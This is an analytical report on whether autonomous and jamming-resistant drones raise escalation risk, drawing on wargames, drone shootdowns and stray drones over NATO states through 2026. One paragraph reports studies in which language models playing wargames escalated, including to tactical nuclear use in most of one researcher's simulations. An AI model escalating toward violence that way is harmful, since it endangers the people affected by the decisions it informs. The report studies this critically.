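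*Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* also compared different mixes of people and machines. The risk of escalation was generally lower when highly autonomous systems operated under people who made most of the decisions, because those people had more time to look for a way out and were likely to understand signals better than an algorithm would. The risk was higher when machines made most of the decisions and people were out of the loop, although mistakes then did less harm because fewer lives were at stake. This last comparison is described in the article as the most speculative. It matters for weapons built for jamming because losing a link during an operation can move a force from the safer arrangement to the riskier one without anyone deciding to do so.

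The evidence that machines misread signals is weaker than some later accounts suggest. RAND's study says only that machines "will likely be worse" at understanding human signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. It lists this among the implications for deterrence, separately from what RAND learned in its wargame. The judgement is reasonable and comes from people who had watched the game, but they did not measure it. Sacks nevertheless cites the study when writing that recent wargames have demonstrated that autonomous systems are less capable of understanding signals, and the article on nuclear deterrence also presents this as a result of the game.

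RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends wargaming more scenarios. One escalation in one game is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with an underlying escalation rate anywhere from 2.5 to 100 per cent. The study also had no matching game without autonomous systems, so the players might have escalated without them. If half of games with such systems escalated and a fifth of games without them did, researchers would need about 39 games of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

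The machines in the game were also imaginary. Someone had to decide how quickly and aggressively they would act, and a designer who expects autonomous weapons to be fast and aggressive may build that expectation into the game. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, note that wargames also push people towards action in a way that real life does not. Players have come to take part and get bored if they do nothing for three turns, while a real government may be glad to do nothing for a week.

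Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a later experiment with more teams, reported in *Human vs. Machine*. They asked 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, to advise the American president during a confrontation with Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams first set the rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had trained, but neither had a statistically clear effect on the teams' choices. With only about five teams for each combination, the researchers could easily have missed an effect.

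The researchers then told every team that the weapon had malfunctioned and killed members of the militia. The teams' next moves depended on whether China escalated or tried to preserve the status quo. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people keep reading each other's signals after a machine makes a fatal mistake. But the teams played the side that owned the weapon, so their choices don't show whether the government that had lost people would have believed the killings were a mistake.

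Lamparth and colleagues also had language models play the game, but such exercises provide little evidence about weapons built for jamming. A language model in a wargame reads about a crisis and writes a policy, whereas a drone's software matches sensor data to targets and steers. Researchers also disagree about why the models escalate. Kenneth Payne found that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of his simulations and traced this to the models themselves, while Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame training text full of coercive strategy. League and Dawson suspect that the game's objectives cause the escalation. Their models avoided war in two versions and used nuclear weapons only after one side received an explicit goal of settling a border dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times and say they cannot yet tell which explanation is right.

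## How governments react when drones are shot down or stray

The experts in Lamparth and colleagues' game advised the side whose weapon had killed people by mistake. The other side has a harder decision, because it must first work out whether it has suffered an accident or an attack. Governments have often had to make this judgment about ordinary drones, both when someone shoots one down and when one crashes in the wrong country. Nearly all of these incidents destroyed machines or damaged buildings, so they are weaker evidence of how governments would react to a drone that killed people than of how they react to a lost drone.

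### Lin-Greenberg's wargames

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested remote-controlled restraint on 28 people with military experience. He randomly assigned them to seven teams, each playing a planning cell at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia has a border dispute with Dakastan, an American ally. A Katunian missile shoots down a US reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12, a crewed aircraft that does a similar job, and that all four people aboard had died. The scenario was otherwise the same for every team. Each team had 30 minutes to write a response for a senior commander.

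| What the team did | Four teams that lost a drone | Three teams that lost a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed retaliatory strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military mission to the crash site | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Relied on diplomacy, alerts or a show of force | 4 | 0 |
| Worried that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

Vercesi (2026) writes in *The Remote Revolution* that no team that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft did. The results in the paper confirm this. However, Vercesi wrongly calls the players senior military officers, when they included enlisted personnel and a Pentagon civilian. Lin-Greenberg (2019) also slightly simplified his own result in *Game of Drones* by writing that no drone team took steps to recover the wreckage.

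"Every team" means three teams. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, and three of the seven teams were going to strike anyway, random assignment would have put exactly those three in the crewed games one time in 35. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. The size of the effect is much less certain, because even if half of all such teams would strike over a lost drone, all four teams in the drone games would hold back about 6 per cent of the time.

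Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one said that Katunia was helping the Americans retire old aircraft. But they still wanted to discourage another attack. One team threatened strikes if it happened again, and another moved its flights further from the border. Teams that had lost a crew spoke more angrily, but they also limited their response. One argued at length before deciding to strike a single missile site from Dakastan's airspace. Lin-Greenberg found that both groups mostly discussed preventing future attacks and protecting America's reputation, and talked less about revenge.

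The games could not separate the effect of having a crew aboard from the effect of four deaths. A survey of 158 American military officers came closer to separating them. Each officer read a similar story and chose one of five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. Some read that the aircraft was a drone, and others that its pilot had been killed, captured or rescued. On average, officers chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it had a pilot, even if the pilot survived. They seem to see an attack on people as a different kind of act from an attack on a machine, even when nobody dies.

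Katunia's behaviour was scripted and no team saw an opponent answer its plan, so the experiment measured only a first response. The players were also planners advising a commander, whereas a president would have to consider voters and allies. The Predator was old and cost little more than $4 million. Lin-Greenberg expects that a state could react more strongly if it lost drones repeatedly or had few of them.

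### More drones, more incidents

Governments are also more willing to send drones when they expect to lose only machines. Lin-Greenberg calls this moral hazard, the economists' term for taking more risk when the consequences are less severe. In *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Dizikes (2025) reports Lin-Greenberg's conclusion that drones have made leaders willing to use military force in more situations, although the confrontations have not necessarily escalated. Vercesi summarises the result as more frequent but generally less intense conflicts.

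The effect also applies to defenders. In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot at a rival's drones when they expected little retaliation. Events in September 2025 fit this finding. NATO forces shot at Russian drones over Poland, but later that month NATO pilots intercepted three Russian MiG-31 fighters in Estonian airspace without firing. Večernji list's *Nova drama na istoku Europe* reported that the fighters spent 12 minutes there.

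Drones could make wider fighting more or less likely overall, depending on how much they increase the number of incidents and how much they reduce the chance that each one escalates. As a hypothetical example, suppose that crewed patrols between two rivals produce 10 incidents a year, each with a 4 per cent chance of starting a wider fight. The expected number of wider fights is 0.4 a year. If drones replace the crews and the chance per incident falls to 1 per cent, the expected number falls only if there are fewer than 40 incidents a year. It halves with 20 incidents and doubles with 80. No study has measured the real figures.

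Sending out more weapons built for jamming also creates more chances for software errors. A government that sends out four times as many drones needs software with a quarter of the error rate to stay equally safe.

### Shootdowns of real aircraft

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded by bombing Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Inkstick Media's *Ladder Theory* treats the two incidents as a real-life version of the experiment. However, the jet's pilot died, and Russia may have reacted more strongly because this was the second incident in two months.

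Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk near the Strait of Hormuz on 20 June 2019. The aircraft cost about $130 million, roughly thirty times as much as a Predator, so the incident tests whether governments show restraint only when the drone is cheap. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, while Washington said it had stayed outside. President Trump approved strikes on three Iranian sites and then cancelled them, by his account ten minutes before they were due. He said he had learned that about 150 people might die, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States responded with a cyberattack and more sanctions.

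Trump told reporters, "We had nobody in the drone," and said that a crew would have made a big difference. He also suggested that an Iranian officer had made a mistake. An Iranian commander said that his forces had held their fire against a crewed American patrol aircraft flying nearby, so both governments may have treated crewed and uncrewed aircraft differently. Trump still approved the strikes at first, but he changed his mind because of the number of Iranians who would die. He could call off the strikes because American forces could still receive an order to stop.

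On 14 March 2023 two Russian fighters intercepted an American Reaper drone, worth about $30 million, over the Black Sea and dumped fuel on it. One of the fighters then struck its propeller, and the Reaper's operators brought it down in international waters. Russia denied any contact and said the Reaper had lost control after a sharp manoeuvre. The United States released video of the encounter, summoned the Russian ambassador and kept flying over the Black Sea, reportedly further from Crimea for a time. American commanders said the harassment was deliberate but they did not know whether the pilot had meant to hit the drone, which left open the possibility of an accident. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day.

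Governments do not always retaliate when they lose a crew. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed all 31 people aboard. President Nixon sent a large naval force to the area but did not strike. So the wargame result of three strikes out of three probably overstates how often a real government would attack.

### The drones that entered Poland

About 20 Russian drones crossed into Poland during an attack on Ukraine on the night of 9–10 September 2025. Polish and Dutch jets shot down at least three, the first time NATO aircraft had fired on Russian drones over the alliance's territory. Nobody was hurt. Many of the drones were unarmed decoys. The worst damage was to a house in the village of Wyryki, and Polish media later reported that a missile from a Polish fighter had probably caused it.

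Belarus, Russia's ally, said jamming had pushed some of the drones off course and that it had warned Poland they were coming. Moscow said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland. When Trump suggested the incursion could have been a mistake, the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, publicly replied that it was not. The drones had kept arriving for hours, many directly from Belarus. Jamming alone would tend to scatter drones, which supports Tusk, although counterfeit satellite signals could pull several in the same direction.

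Poland asked its allies for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which a member can invoke when it feels threatened. The alliance sent more aircraft and air defences to its eastern flank, but no member struck Russia. Poland held back even though it rejected the claim that the incursion was an accident, which suggests that the absence of deaths and the danger of war with a nuclear power mattered more to its decision than whether the incursion was deliberate.

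### Jammed drones over NATO countries in 2026

In March 2026 Ukraine stepped up its attacks on Russian oil ports near the Gulf of Finland. Within about 48 hours, drones came down in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia, where one hit the chimney of the Auvere power station. No one was injured and the plant kept running, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). Officials and analysts thought Russian jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation was the likely cause. Interfering with navigation differs from cutting an operator's link, but this case is more relevant to autonomous weapons than the Global Hawk case, because interference probably sent armed drones where nobody had chosen to send them.

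The evidence does not establish Ukraine's claim that Russia steers the drones into NATO countries on purpose, nor does it fully establish that jamming sends them off course. *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (ERR News, 2026) reports that Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, counted 39 drones on 12 days by late November, and that six of the drones crashed in the country. Herem listed human error, technical faults and Russian air defences as possible causes. He said nobody could explain why one drone had flown over Lithuania and Latvia before reaching Estonia on 11 November. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four drones entered the three countries that night and that residents received warnings to take shelter.

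Herem nevertheless accepts Ukraine's word that it does not route drones through Estonia. He reasons that thousands of drones have attacked Russian targets near the border and only 39 have strayed, most of them for a few minutes. Forsal's *Ukraińskie drony spadły na kraje NATO* cites a Finnish military estimate of about 2,500 drones in one week of March. Even if there had been no others all year, the strays would be 1.6 per cent of the total. A government in a peacetime crisis could not reason this way about one drone, because it would not have thousands of flights that stayed on course to compare it with.

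The Baltic governments have responded mildly towards Ukraine. Estonia advised it to choose other routes for its drones. On 19 May, a Romanian fighter on NATO duty shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia. Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026) reports that Kyiv apologised and blamed Russian jamming. Estonia and Latvia also blamed Moscow. Russia would have been much less likely to apologise if the drone had been Russian.

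A drone crash near an oil depot in the Latvian city of Rezekne aggravated a dispute within the governing coalition, and the prime minister, Evika Silina, announced her resignation on 14 May. Russia's foreign intelligence service then claimed that Ukraine was using Latvian territory for attacks and said it knew where Latvia's "decision-making centers" were, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026). Putin later said that Western states do not launch drones from their territory. Radio Svoboda, a Ukrainian-language broadcaster, noted that this contradicts his own intelligence service. A stray drone can therefore give a third country grounds for a threat even when the drone's owner and the country it hits agree that it was an accident.

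ERR News quotes Herem as saying that, at the border, Russia avoids firing its air defences towards Estonia and Estonia does the same in return. This lets some drones through, but it keeps stray shells from causing a second incident.

On 29 May a Russian attack drone hit an apartment block in Galati, Romania, near the Ukrainian border, and slightly injured two people. It was the first time a drone from the war had hurt anyone in Romania. A Romanian general said the country was not under attack (Magramo, 2026, *NATO members condemn Russia after drone slams into Romania apartment building*), while the foreign minister called the strike a serious escalation. The government closed the Russian consulate in Constanta and expelled the consul (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Russian drone targeting Ukraine goes astray, crashes into apartment building*). Neither report attributes the crash to jamming.

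On 5 June a Ukrainian naval drone exploded in the port of Constanta. The Ukrainian navy said the drone had lost control under Russian electronic warfare and that it had given Romania information to prevent casualties, according to a statement quoted by John (2026) in *Putin*. The Romanian president confirmed that the drone was Ukrainian and blamed Russia, according to Sputnik's *Romanian President Admits Drone That Struck Major Regional Port Was Ukrainian* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in the story, but the two accounts agree on who owned the drone. This is the closest case to a weapon escaping its owner's control. It was also the easiest to forgive, because Ukraine was a friend of Romania, gave a warning and admitted losing control.

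Romania's defence ministry had found drone fragments on 47 occasions since the war began, 12 of them in 2026, according to i24NEWS's *Russian drone hits Romanian apartment building, injuring two*. The monthly rate in 2026 was roughly three times that of the earlier war years. By mid-August Romania had shot down its fourth Russian drone, according to Romania Insider's *Romania shoots down fourth Russian drone on national territory* (2026). Lin-Greenberg's work would predict many incidents with little damage, although these came from a neighbouring war and not from Russia's greater willingness to send drones to Romania.

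### When people die

Governments would probably show the same restraint after losing an autonomous drone as after losing a remote-controlled one, since neither has anyone aboard, although Lin-Greenberg still lists more autonomous drones among the unanswered questions. For an autonomous drone that kills the other side's soldiers, a better guide is the part of his experiment in which four Americans died and every team wanted to strike.

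The United States responded more forcefully to drone attacks in the Middle East after one killed American soldiers. From October 2023, Iran-backed militias attacked American bases in Iraq and Syria more than 150 times with drones and rockets, and the United States answered with occasional small strikes. On 28 January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. Five days later, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. The fact that the drone carried no crew did not soften the American response, but President Biden still chose not to strike Iran itself.

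The attack on Tower 22 was deliberate, so it cannot show whether the response to an accident would have been different. The missile that killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodow on 15 November 2022 is a more useful example. For some hours, many people feared that Russia had attacked a NATO country. American and Polish officials then said that it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile that had missed its target, and Poland took no action against Ukraine. Radar tracks helped allied governments reach that view quickly. If the missile had come from Russia, the tracks would have been just as clear, but Poland would have had less reason to accept that the strike was unintended.

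Lin-Greenberg's players wanted to strike after losing a crew largely to prevent another attack. The same reasoning could apply if a drone kills soldiers because of a software fault, since its owner may have hundreds more with the same fault. The soldiers' government could fully accept that the deaths were accidental and still want to destroy the other drones before they kill more people. The owner could remove that motive by grounding its drones, but it could not recall those already flying without a communications link.

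The victims' government might also have less time to decide how to respond. Trump could reconsider after the Global Hawk was shot down because no American families were grieving and no further attack seemed imminent. The deaths at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station are no guide here, because Russia and Ukraine were already fighting a full-scale war.

### Blaming the machine

Governments have blamed technical faults for stray weapons before, with mixed success. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan, where it damaged property but hurt nobody. Two days later India blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Pakistan rejected the explanation as too simple and demanded a joint investigation, but it did not retaliate. The fault turned out to be largely human, and in August India dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure.

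Britain more readily accepted Moscow's claim that a malfunction caused a missile to be fired near a British surveillance aircraft that September. The defence secretary told Parliament that British analysts agreed. Perhaps the analysts had not yet heard the later account of a misread instruction, or perhaps ministers preferred an explanation that let them resume the flights with fighter escorts and take the matter no further.

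Pakistan, Poland and Britain all chose not to retaliate, although Pakistan and Poland doubted the excuse they were given and only Britain accepted it. No one died in these cases, so the excuses may have made little difference. Iran did not retaliate for the deadly *Vincennes* shootdown either, even though it disbelieved the excuse. But it was exhausted by eight years of fighting Iraq, and a government in a stronger position might have responded differently.

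Investigators can often identify a weapon's maker from physical evidence without learning what anyone intended. After the Galati strike, Putin suggested that the drone might have been Ukrainian. Știrile ProTV's *Fost analist CIA, despre explozia de la Galați* reports that Romania's defence minister invited Russian experts to check the serial numbers on the parts. It also quotes Paul Goble, a former CIA analyst, who was certain that Putin had approved the use of drones against Romania. Goble offered no evidence from the wreckage, and serial numbers could not show whether Putin had given approval.

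Governments judge intention partly from the circumstances. On 20 November 2026, two Russian missiles and a suspected drone came down in Poland. The prime minister called this a likely provocation because European troops were exercising in the country, according to PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026). A Swedish pilot had permission to shoot down one of the missiles but held fire because bad weather kept him from confirming what it was, according to The Vanguard USA's *NATO Council Meets on Russian Missiles That Hit Poland* (2026). Nobody was injured, and Poland asked for more allied aircraft. An accident during the exercise would have looked just as suspicious.

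Research on blame has mostly focused on how people judge their own country's leaders. In a survey experiment published in 2015, the political scientist James Igoe Walsh found that people still held political and military leaders responsible when an autonomous weapon caused harm, though they also blamed its designers. A foreign government that has lost soldiers is unlikely to be more lenient toward those leaders than their own public is.

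A government can make its claim of an accident more believable by taking steps that would harm a deliberate attacker's interests. Ukraine admitted that stray drones were its own, apologised, and offered to send experts to help protect Latvia's airspace. A rival whose autonomous weapon had killed another country's soldiers could share its flight data, let outsiders inspect the software and ground every similar weapon, but doing so would expose military secrets and weaken its forces during a crisis. If it blamed the software but kept flying similar weapons, the other government would have good reason to doubt the excuse.
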